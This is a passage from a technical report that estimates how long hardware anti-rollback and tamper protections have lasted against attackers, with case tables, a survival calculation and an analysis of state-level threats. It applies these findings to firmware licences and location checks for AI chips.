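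| iPhone XS to SE of 2020 | Sep 2018 | Jun 2026 (7.8 years) | Same | Boot ROM flaw | New chips only | Research |
| iPhone 4S to X | Oct 2011 | Sep 2019 (7.9 years) | Same | Boot ROM flaw | New chips only | Research, unapproved software |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 (12.3 years) | None | Fault injection | New chips only | Research, preservation |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | None in 1.5 years | None | | | |
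| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | None known in 5.9 years | None | | | |
| iPhone 12 and later | Autumn 2020 | None in 6.1 years | None | | | |
| Xbox One S and later | Aug 2016 | None in 9.6 years | None | | | |

Attackers can take over a PlayStation 5 that runs older firmware, but no known public method returns an updated console to that firmware, so its anti-rollback counts as unbroken. The iPhone rows cover only the main processor, except for the 5c's passcode counter.

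Deciding which breaks are scalable also takes some judgement. The AMD attack counts as scalable because the equipment was cheap and a stolen key works on other machines. The Xbox One attack does not, since TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

### A survival estimate by hand

The Kaplan-Meier formula, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, takes the four unbroken protections into account:

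S(t) = the product, over every break time up to t, of (1 − d/n)

S(t) is the estimated share of protections still unbroken t years after first sale. For each time at which any protection broke, d is the number that broke then, and n is the number that were unbroken and under observation just before. The Switch 2, for example, counts towards n only for its first 1.5 years.

| Years since first sale | Event | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
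|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nvidia's limit breaks | 17 | 16/17 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | iPhone approvals and DirecTV H break | 16 | 14/16 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | AMD breaks | 14 | 13/14 | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | Switch and Sky 09 break | 13 | 11/13 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | Switch 2 drops out unbroken | | | 0.65 |
| 1.8 | Xbox 360 breaks | 10 | 9/10 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | DirecTV HU breaks | 9 | 8/9 | 0.52 |
| 3.0 | iPhone 5c breaks | 8 | 7/8 | 0.45 |
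| 4.1 | PlayStation 3 breaks | 7 | 6/7 | 0.39 |
| 5.9 and 6.1 | PlayStation 5 and iPhone 12 drop out unbroken | | | 0.39 |
| 7.8 | iPhone XS group breaks | 4 | 3/4 | 0.29 |
| 7.9 | iPhone 4S group breaks | 3 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
| 9.6 | Later Xboxes drop out unbroken | | | 0.19 |
| 12.3 | Xbox One breaks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median is 3.0 years, the time at which S(t) first falls to one half or below. Leaving out the four unbroken protections would have lowered it to 1.8 years. S(t) ends at zero because the original Xbox One, the only protection with a record as long as 12.3 years, broke at that point. This does not mean that no protection can last longer.

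If only scalable breaks count, the calculation is the same up to 1.1 years, when S is 11/17, or 0.65. The DirecTV HU card break then lowers S to 0.58. The iPhone 5c leaves the calculation at 3.0 years without lowering S, because the published attack required removing a chip from each phone. The PlayStation 3 break lowers S to 0.58 × 7/8 = 0.51, and the fault injection attack on the Xbox 360 lowers it to 0.51 × 6/7 = 0.44. The median is 5.8 years, nearly twice as long as when all breaks count.

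Soldering a chip into every Xbox 360 is arguably not scalable. If only the console's 2025 software attack counts, the median rises again, to 7.8 years. The table omits DirecTV's fourth card because its withdrawal date is unclear. Including it would leave the medians at 3.0 and 5.8 years, even if the card stayed unbroken from 2002 to 2008.

The choice of products matters more. Pirates who copied a television card's secrets did not really defeat anti-rollback, and Nvidia's mining limit restricted what a card could compute, not which version it ran. Without those four cases, the median survival time is 7.8 years under either definition of a break. For first breaks, the estimated share of products still unbroken (S) is 0.51 after the PlayStation 3 is broken, so one more early failure would lower the median from 7.8 years to 4.1.

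These figures are only an illustration, because the sample is small and hand-picked, and several of its products come from the same few companies. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 21% to 70% for the share of protections that survive three years, and even that assumes a random sample of seventeen. The 45% result is therefore not a forecast of the chance that a new chip's protection will last three years.

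### Earlier tallies

Hackers made their own comparison long before most of these breaks. At a 2007 conference, Michael Steil showed a table of devices and how long each had taken to hack. He published an updated version in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), and fail0verflow used the same table in its December 2010 talk on the PlayStation 3.

| Device | Year of release | Time until someone hacked it |
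|---|---|---|
| dbox2, a pay-television receiver | 2000 | 3 months |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months |
| Original Xbox | 2001 | 4 months |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months from the removal of Linux |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks |
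| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day |

The protections here held for a median of about three and a half months, roughly a tenth of the three-year estimate. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* gave similar figures for the three big consoles and reported that the PlayStation 3's protections lasted four years, far longer than those of most consoles.

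The gap exists mainly because the hackers timed an easier attack. They measured how long it took for somebody to first run unauthorised software, whether or not the device had any protection against rollback. Of the four consoles whose features bushing and colleagues compared in the same talk, only the Xbox 360 had fuses to prevent downgrades. It lasted about 12 months by their measure, 21 months until someone got around its fuses, and almost six years until a break that worked on nearly every unit.

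One reader of Steil's article objected that the table's entries were not comparable. On the original Xbox, attackers defeated the whole chain of trust, while some newer devices had only a flaw that an update could fix. A claim that a device "lasted four years" therefore means little unless the reader also knows what kind of failure ended that period.

### Which failures matter most

No single cause dominates the thirteen first breaks. Boot ROM flaws caused three (the Switch and two groups of iPhones). In three more, attackers disturbed or measured the checks (both Xboxes and AMD), and in another three they restored or replayed old data (the first iPhone approvals, the iPhone 5c and the DirecTV H card). Problems with keys caused two (Sky 09 and the PlayStation 3). Nvidia's mining limit failed because of a mistaken release, and nobody has published how pirates broke the HU card.

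The consequences differ much more than the counts. Ranking the failures by whether the maker can repair devices already sold, and then by how many devices one discovery exposes, gives this order:

1. Flawed boot code is the worst. One discovery exposes every device with that code, the attack is usually cheap to repeat, and no update can remove the flaw. The Wii had a related problem: bushing and colleagues counted 30 million vulnerable bootloaders among 73 million consoles.
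2. Lost or misused keys are rarer, but a stolen signing key defeats every version check that trusts it. After losing its keys in 2010, Sony rebuilt the PlayStation 3's start-up process around the one root loader whose keys were still secret. According to Benadjila and Renard, attackers got those too, after several months of work, and only consoles that left the factory with the newer firmware were safe.
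3. Checks that can be made to err are also beyond the reach of an update when the boot ROM performs them. They rank lower because attackers usually have to open and modify each device.
4. Devices left unpatched are probably the most common problem. They do not appear among the thirteen breaks because there was no working protection to time. Android phone makers left many flawed programs usable, but a maker can fix most such cases by raising the minimum version.
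5. Mistakes by the maker vary too much for a general remedy. Leftover factory and service modes are one recurring type, and they helped attackers on both the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. Tsang, in *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, adds the PlayStation Portable, whose service mode people could enable by changing a battery's serial number.
6. Counters whose state can be restored caused some of the quickest breaks, but designers now know how to prevent them, as Apple did with both its approvals and its passcode counter.

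These categories overlap. Sony's misuse of its signing key was also a maker's mistake, as is every flaw in boot code. Tsang reviewed five console breaks and concluded that most attacks exploit oversights in how companies implement security requirements, not gaps in the requirements. Tsang also rates auditing another company's firmware as one of the hardest tasks for a console maker. Nintendo faced this task with the Switch, because the flaw was in Nvidia's boot ROM.

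### How often the fuse or counter itself failed

Three of the broken products stored version counts in fuses: the Xbox 360, the Switch and the original Xbox One. Nobody publicly defeated any of them by changing a burned fuse. On the Xbox 360, attackers forged the record that the console compared with its fuses. On the Switch and the Xbox One, they took control before the console reached the check.

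Rewritable memory did much worse than fuses. Attackers restored old contents to the iPhone 5c's storage chip and to DirecTV's H cards, and Fukami and Buurke overwrote replay-protected phone memory in a laboratory. Among the dated cases, the stored record itself failed in both that relied on rewritable memory and in none of the three that relied on fuses.

Three cases are not enough to show that fuses are reliable. If attackers could defeat the fuses in half of all products, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three held. Attackers also had no reason to alter a fuse while an easier route was open. If makers closed the easier routes, more people would study the fuses.

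Fuses have a weaker record at keeping secrets. Benadjila and Renard report that nobody had extracted the key that each PlayStation 3 keeps in its fuses, but attackers did obtain the equivalent keys from Xbox 360s. Academic teams extracted AMD's endorsement keys, which the chip computes from a secret in its fuses. A burned bit is hard to change, but the chip has to read the secret to use it, and an attacker who controls the chip at that moment may be able to read it too.

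### Biases in the record

Typical survival times look shorter than they are because famous products and dramatic breaks get the most attention. Hackers drew up the 2010 table from devices that interested them, and almost all of them had already been broken. A protection that works on an industrial controller for 20 years is rarely written about.

Survival times based on published attacks can be too long, because some protections were broken earlier in secret. The FBI bought a way into an iPhone 5c in March 2016, six months before Skorobogatov published his attack on the phone's counter. If the FBI's method also got past the counter, using the March date lowers the median time to first break from 3.0 years to 2.5. Specialists also broke Sky's 11 and 12 cards without publishing, so no dates are available for those breaks.

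A study of software flaws gives some idea of how long such secrets last. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, examined more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the data came from a private group that develops attacks and whose members are active in the market for them.

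The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) puts the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw at 5.7% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw would have a roughly two in three chance (0.943^6.9) of avoiding rediscovery for 6.9 years.

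These numbers do not apply directly to hardware. At least two groups found the Switch's boot ROM flaw within months of each other, so rediscovery can be much faster when many people study one popular chip. The result also depends on the sample, since a different study by RAND found an average life of about three years for flaws in the software that runs business computer systems. But if even a few of the seventeen protections were secretly broken in this way, the estimate measures how long the public remained unaware of a break rather than how long the protection worked.

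Attackers also had more motive to break some devices than others. Steil saw a clear relationship between the quality of a device's security and the time it took to hack, with two exceptions. The PlayStation 3 lasted longer than expected, which Steil attributed to Sony's support for Linux. The GameCube had rather weak security but lasted 12 months because hackers were busy with the more powerful original Xbox. That was as long as the Xbox 360 lasted with a hypervisor, encrypted memory and fuses.

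Even the motives in the table are uncertain. Steil argued that hackers had attacked the devices in the table's 2007 version to run Linux or their own programs, and that free games were a side effect. Several readers called this absurd and pointed to the Xbox 360's disc-drive hack, which was made to play copied discs. Felix Domke replied that this hack was a separate attack and irrelevant to the table. People who attack consoles have legal and social reasons to favor one explanation, so their accounts cannot settle the question.

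The number of people who use a break is also a poor measure of how hard it was. bushing and colleagues counted a million users of their program for running unofficial software on the Wii, or about one for every 73 consoles, although the Wii's protections had lasted only a month.

Designs improved over the three decades too. All six protections first sold before 2010 fell within about four years. Of the eleven sold since then, six lasted more than five years. Apple or Microsoft made five of those six, so the improvement may reflect the work of two unusually capable companies more than progress across the industry. Two of the other newer protections, AMD's version-dependent keys and Nvidia's mining limit, fell within months.

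## What is public about state-level attackers and the strongest tamper protection

Hobbyists, pirates and researchers carried out most of the thirteen breaks in that comparison. They had little money and few devices, and most of them published or sold what they found. A government that wanted to escape controls on its AI chips would have far greater resources and good reason to keep any break secret. There is little public evidence of what such an attacker can do, or of how long the strongest tamper protection would resist it.

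### What a state can bring to an attack

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting AI companies' most valuable models from theft by governments, gives the most specific public estimate of state-level attackers' capabilities. It assumes that a leading state's top-priority operations are comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, working for years with up to $1 billion. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement of any particular agency.

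A state also has advantages that a hobbyist could not get with money alone. Its laboratories can use the same fault-diagnosis machines that chipmakers do, and some of these machines can cut and rewire single connections inside a chip. It can destroy hundreds of chips while learning how to open one safely. It can recruit people at the companies that design and make the chips, or break into those companies' networks. The Intercept (2015) reported that American and British agencies broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole large numbers of encryption keys. With those keys, the agencies did not need to defeat the cards' own protection.

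The law restrains a state much less than it restrains a hobbyist. Nintendo could ban modified consoles, and a court could imprison a seller of hacking tools, but a government attacking chips in its own data centres faces neither threat at home. It can order its engineers to help and forbid them to talk about it. It can also pressure any supplier within its reach, as the FBI did when it obtained a court order requiring Apple to sign a special version of iOS.

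A state that wants to appear law-abiding still has to limit the size of its operation, because inspections, foreign intelligence services and whistleblowers make a large secret operation riskier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a state secretly breaking a treaty might involve hundreds of specialists, while one breaking it openly could use thousands. A company cheating a domestic regulator would probably trust only a few employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

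Thiergart and colleagues' defences rely heavily on guarded and shielded buildings. This works when an AI company is defending its own models against outsiders, but not when the building's owner is the attacker.

### The CIA-backed research on Apple's chips

The best public evidence of a state attacking this kind of protection comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to The Intercept, US government-funded researchers from Sandia National Laboratories presented work on Apple's devices at a secret annual CIA-sponsored conference. The conference began in 2006, the year before the first iPhone went on sale.

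In 2011 the researchers gave two presentations on the A4, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the original iPad. They wanted a key, identical in every A4, that Apple used to encrypt the system software. One presentation covered working out the key from the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, without opening the chip, and the other covered extracting the key physically. According to an abstract, success would let the researchers decrypt the start-up firmware, look for flaws and develop attacks on every product that used the chip.

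This was a decryption key, like those hobbyists took from the PlayStation 5. Getting it would not have defeated anti-rollback by itself, but it could have helped the attackers find a flaw that would.

The Intercept found nothing in the documents about how successful the attempts were or whether any agency used the results. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, understood The Intercept's report to mean that the researchers had extracted a secret key, which goes further than the report itself. Even the conference programme gave no description of a 2012 presentation on the next chip, the A5, and referred interested people to a CIA official by secure phone or email.

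One remark in the documents suggests that American agencies were not far ahead of the public at the time. The researchers wrote that the intelligence community was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, which Apple eventually fixed. Hobbyists had published a permanent boot ROM flaw in the iPhone 4 in October 2010. But researchers seeking attention and money have a reason to stress how few flaws their customers can use.

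According to the leaked US intelligence budget, the Analysis of Target Systems Project received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. It was supposed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. Dividing one year's funding and staff by 50 gives about $700,000 and four people per product. This is a crude average, because the project had other tasks and some products must have been much harder than others.

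| Attack or programme | People | Money | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection on AMD server chips, 2021 | A small academic team | About $42 of equipment | Published experiment |
| Analysis of Target Systems Project, 2012 | More than 200 | $35 million in one year, for many products | Leaked budget |
| Top-priority operation assumed by Thiergart and colleagues | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion over several years | Planning assumption |

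The documents show that a state studied the hardware keys of a popular chip within about a year of its release and planned to attack dozens of security products. They do not record how long any of those products withstood attack. They are well over a decade old and concern only the United States and its close allies. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could probably find the same flaws. That is a reasonable view, but it is not evidence that they did.

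### The strongest commercial enclosures

Banks have long needed to protect cryptographic keys from people with physical access to the hardware, so they keep the keys in small, sealed computers. Many buyers judge these computers by FIPS 140, a US government standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys. The IBM 4758, a card that fitted inside a PC, was the first of these computers to pass at level 4, the strictest of the standard's four levels.

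The card cost about $4,000. IBM encased its electronics in resin behind a protective membrane and added shielding, temperature and X-ray sensors, and backup batteries. The card was tamper-responsive, meaning it would erase its keys if it detected someone breaking in.

In November 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed they could extract keys from the IBM 4758 card without opening it. The attack, described in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, required a bank insider with the right permission, about 20 minutes alone with the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. It exploited a design flaw in the banking software's commands for handling keys. The keys at risk included those banks used to calculate customers' PINs, and one such key could cover tens of thousands of accounts.

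According to the University of Cambridge researchers, IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year before the publication. IBM released a fix by 5 February 2002. Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote on a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack using the method.

The enclosure had worked as intended, but the level 4 certificate covered only the hardware and firmware. The operating system had passed only at level 3, and the banking software had never been validated. Bond and Clayton questioned the certificate's value to a bank if it did not cover the commands the bank would use. An AI chip in a perfect enclosure would have the same problem if attackers could trick its licensing software into approving forbidden work.

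In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating. *Technical Options* reports that nobody had publicly broken any of them. It adds that the makers disclose little about how the protection works, and that outsiders don't know how well it would withstand a state attacker.

This record is harder to interpret than the Xbox One's. Millions of people owned a console and many wanted to unlock it, while few people outside banks and large companies have a reason to buy a level 4 device, let alone destroy several. Those who do study them may work for governments. The lack of a public break could therefore reflect excellent protection, a lack of attempts, or successful attempts that stayed secret.

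Passing level 4 also does not show that a device can withstand a state-level attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly aim to stop such attackers. A device for protecting AI models from them would need stronger defences against physical, electromagnetic and power-analysis attacks.

### A prize for a secret in antifuses

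Unlike IBM, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, invited the public to attack its product. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a chip that sells for about a dollar and has secure boot, detectors for fault injection and antifuses for storing keys. The company offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the antifuses, and later doubled the prize.

In January 2025, about five months after the launch, the company's chief executive, Eben Upton, published *Security through transparency*, which announced four winners. Each received the full $20,000. All four attacks required physical access. Three used fault injection, in one case with a home-built laser system. The fourth team, from the security company IOActive, used a focused ion beam, which cuts into chips on a microscopic scale, to read the state of the antifuses directly.

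Designers valued antifuses partly because a closed one is hard to tell from an open one, even under a microscope. IOActive's result shows that a well-equipped attacker can overcome this difficulty on at least one modern chip. But none of the winners reopened a closed antifuse. The challenge is therefore stronger evidence against storing secrets in antifuses than against using them for a ratchet, whose value does not need to be secret. The chip also costs about a dollar, and an AI-chip maker could afford to spend more on protection.

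Raspberry Pi's challenge shows how useful a paid test can be. The prize attracted four successful attacks in less than half a year, and the company could use the results to improve its next chips. Bank security modules have gone years without a public break, but that record provides no comparable information.

### Ninety-four seals

If makers cannot stop a state from opening an enclosure, they could try to ensure that opening it leaves traces. A tamper-evident seal should show an inspector that somebody has been inside, although it does not resist an attacker for long. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals and cameras for decades.

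In the best-known tests of seals, done in the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 94 kinds of seal, some commercial and some developed by the US government. The team found quick, cheap and low-tech ways to defeat all 94 without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would notice. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones.

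Johnston's team also thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used and inspected them, would make them much stronger. Newer designs can do more than a wire loop or a sticker. For example, an enclosure can derive a secret key from tiny physical variations in its walls, so that drilling through them destroys the key. *Technical Options* accepts that attackers can apparently defeat some older seals, but expects that doing so unnoticed on many chips in a data centre would be difficult.

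How much inspectors can tolerate a weak seal depends on how many chips they check. If a share *f* of a large fleet has been opened, an inspection notices an opened chip with probability *p*, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f* × *p*)^*n*

Suppose a state has opened 1% of its chips and inspectors check 300. If they recognise every opened chip they check, they have a 95% chance of catching the state. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to 26%, and they would have to check about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. If the state can restore the seal perfectly, inspectors can't recognise any opened chips, however many they check.

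### Must tampering be impossible, or only detectable?

*Technical Options* concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost of defeating each additional one is hard to estimate. That cost matters more than whether a state can open a single enclosure, because a state that wanted to escape a licensing rule might need to modify many thousands of chips.

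Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues from this that AI chips don't have to be tamper-proof. States can cut into a chip, probe its wiring and reverse-engineer it, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and make cheating by states detectable. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to detect the misuse of nuclear material rather than make it physically impossible.

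Whether chip-by-chip attacks scale depends on the time per chip and the failure rate, and nobody has published either. If a workstation needs one day per chip, fifty workstations could modify 10,000 chips in 200 days, which is well within a state's means. If each chip takes a month, the same fifty could modify only 600 a year. Every chip ruined in the process also leaves one fewer to use. On the Xbox 360, the cost per console kept falling after the first fault injection attack, as hobbyists simplified the work.

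The reward for unlocking an AI chip is also much larger than for unlocking a console. Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than $600. A leading AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a government under export controls may be unable to buy more at any price. Such a government could rationally spend more on unlocking a chip than the chip cost.

Some attacks don't have to be repeated on every chip. For example, an attacker can use one stolen key to impersonate many AMD or Intel processors. If an AI chip's design has a similar weakness, a state needs to open only one enclosure, which it can buy through an intermediary and never show to an inspector. Ansari's argument is therefore strongest for controls that work inside each chip separately, and weaker for attestation unless the verifier keeps a strict list of chips.

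In practice, attackers also don't fit neatly into Ansari's three tiers. Ansari assigns the cutting and editing of circuits to states, but IOActive used a focused ion beam to compete for a $20,000 prize. Even if only governments and chipmakers can afford to buy such equipment, others may be able to rent it by the hour.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone will act on it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step where inspectors can visit, and tamper-proof chips later to reduce the need for inspections. *Technical Options* similarly considers tamper evidence sufficient for checking whether a state is keeping to an agreement. But such evidence won't deter a state that has decided to leave the agreement. To stop that state, the chip would have to disable itself before the state could remove the chip's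 controls.

Ansari and *Technical Options* both warn that a state could insert a weakness into a chip during design or manufacturing. Neither kind of enclosure addresses this danger, because every copy would leave the factory with an intact seal. If rival states help design the protection so that all of them can trust it, they also get an opportunity to weaken it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect such interference, finds that none gives enough protection on its own, and recommends combining several.

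### Eighteen months to four years

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Gekker and colleagues cite an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists tampering by states. Gekker and colleagues want this protection for a sealed module that would store an AI model and run it without ever releasing a copy.

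The estimate deserves caution. The sources that give it are probably not independent, and they do not all describe the same product. Gekker and colleagues credit it to a 2023 book chapter, but CNAS gave the same range in January 2024 as its own estimate for making AI chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof. Ansari takes the range from CNAS and adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If a leading firm had started when CNAS published its estimate, the shorter period would have ended in July 2025. A year after that, Gekker and colleagues still described the complete module as likely several years from production.

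It would also be hard to tell whether an enclosure could withstand a state-level attacker. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial testing service can fully imitate the most capable states. They recommend government-led tests and better specifications for private ones. Their paper discloses that several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. Still, their point fits the record of enclosures so far, because a maker can meet every published standard without learning how well its product would resist attack in a state's laboratory.

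### How AI changes attack and defence

AI is making it easier to study a product's software and find flaws in it. Gekker and colleagues report that AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world programming tasks in early 2024, while the best solved more than 75% by late 2025. The hobbyist who broke into the Switch 2 in October 2026 had help from a coding agent. An attacker with a readable copy of a chip's firmware could use similar tools to search it for flaws. Decryption keys like the one Sandia's researchers wanted from the A4 are therefore probably more valuable than in 2011.

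The AI boom is also making computing power more plentiful, and some of it could be used to break older signing keys. *Technical Options* cites an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. Many devices check signatures with RSA, which is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 2020 researchers did this for an 829-bit number.

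By the standard estimate for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work to factor as that number, which a state could probably manage. A 2048-bit key takes more than a hundred billion times as much work as that number, so computing power alone does not threaten devices that use keys that long. But a device whose boot ROM trusts a 1024-bit key cannot switch to a longer one, and anyone who factored that key could sign software as the device's maker.

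AI can also help defenders. Gekker and colleagues suggest using it to translate old code into programming languages that prevent many memory errors, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, is already trying to do. Gekker and colleagues also warn that current AI systems often write insecure code.

AI could also make it easier to prove that code is free of certain flaws, with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Such proofs have taken too much work for most products. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Nvidia appears to have used such proofs for security code on its AI chips, according to *Technical Options*.

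A proof of this kind could have exposed the buffer overflow in the Switch's boot ROM before Nvidia made the chip. Boot code is well suited to such proofs because it is short and permanent. Gekker and colleagues hope that a sealed module with only a few functions would also be simple enough to verify.

But a proof covers only the properties that its writers thought to specify. Bond and Clayton's attack on the IBM 4758 used commands that worked as IBM specified them, so a proof that the code matched the specification would not have stopped it. Proofs about software also assume that the chip executes instructions correctly, and fault injection makes that assumption false. If AI removes most of the mistakes in boot code, attackers will have to rely more on physical methods and stolen keys, where a state has the greatest advantage over a hobbyist.

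Timing favours the attacker too. A chipmaker has to finish its proofs of the boot ROM before production, using the AI available at the time. Attackers can keep trying with better AI for as long as the chip is in use.

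## What the record predicts for firmware licences and location checks

Sealed enclosures and boot code with computer-checked proofs would have to go into new chips, but firmware licences and location checks could run on AI chips already in data centres. A firmware licence stops a chip from working unless a regulator has given current permission. A location check times a chip's replies to a trusted server to estimate how far from the server the chip can be. Licences depend much more heavily on anti-rollback than location checks do.

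### A licence for 10^15 clock cycles

James Petrie's 2024 design for firmware licences is a form of offline licensing, so called because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, allows it a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) and carries a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. After secure boot, the chip in Petrie's design goes through these steps:

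1. It looks for a licence in its storage. If it finds none, it requests one and does no other work.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the allowance. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. It records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It lowers the meter as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

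The chip's identity prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the record of used licences prevents the owner from reusing an old one. The ratchet prevents a return to firmware that has no licence check.

Petrie expected the design to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limit because the chip does not need to detect what its owner is computing. The estimate was about three months for a first version and six for a more robust one.

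Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, chips with none in reserve would halt within that time.

Such short licences may not be practical, because the chip needs somewhere safe to record each one. If it used ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy, as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone 5c. Petrie suggests using spare fuses instead, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If 100 spare fuses have to last five years, the chip can use one licence every 18 days. Weekly licences would use up the fuses in less than two years, and a chip with ten spare fuses would need licences lasting six months. The fewer fuses a chip has, the longer each licence must last, and the longer the chip can run after the regulator withdraws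 permission. Switching the chip off makes the shortage worse, because the chip loses whatever is left of its current licence.

Petrie's alternative needs no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it must get a new approval from the regulator, tied to random data, as an iPhone must from Apple for each update. The drawback is that someone has to get a message to the regulator and back every time a chip restarts.

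Owners could also save licences for later. At 18 days each, ten saved licences would keep a chip running for six months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before sending more.

### Who should hold the regulator's key?

Taking a chip apart would not help anyone forge a licence, because the chip contains only the regulator's public key. Every Sky television card, by contrast, held the master secret. The danger is that someone obtains the private key, which would let them issue unlimited licences for every chip.

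Petrie proposes that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence. If a licence needs signatures from two of three regulators, a thief has to steal two keys to forge one. If one regulator loses its key, the other two can still sign licences, so the loss doesn't halt every chip.

The number of signatures a licence needs also determines who can switch chips off. Suppose two rival states each hold one key. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips without limit. If both are needed, each state can halt the other's chips by refusing to sign. A third key holder would settle disputes, but that holder and one of the states could together halt the other state's chips, so each state would need to trust the third holder a great deal.

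The chipmaker's signing key needs as much protection as the regulator's key, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the chipmaker's key or get an employee to add a backdoor. If the regulator's key leaked, it would be easier to replace, since the chipmaker could put a new public key in the next firmware release and raise the ratchet. But owners with forged licences would have no reason to install that release.

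Petrie would let the maker distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because a maker might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

### What Nvidia documents about its own chips

The design requires secure boot, rollback protection and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product brief lists the first two for the H100. Petrie infers that the chip also has memory the owner cannot rewrite, because rollback protection needs a safe place to store the minimum firmware version. It is unclear how much of that memory is free for recording licences.

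The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the H100's secure boot in more detail. In the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successor, Blackwell, a dedicated security processor starts from an unchangeable boot ROM as soon as the chip has power. It checks the signature on a second program, which then checks and starts the main firmware. The previous generation needed more stages, and the driver had to coordinate them. The signatures use RSA keys of about 3,000 bits, which attackers cannot break with computing power alone. The document does not describe a ratchet, so the public evidence for one on the H100 is mainly Nvidia's product brief and its compatibility rules.

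A licence also has no effect on a chip that never receives the licensing firmware. Nvidia could install it on new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither would persuade the owner of a smuggled chip. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips can keep their current firmware for as long as they work.

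### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A location check doesn't stop a chip from working. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Malaysia, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China. Satellite positioning would be less useful, because the signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake, according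 to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

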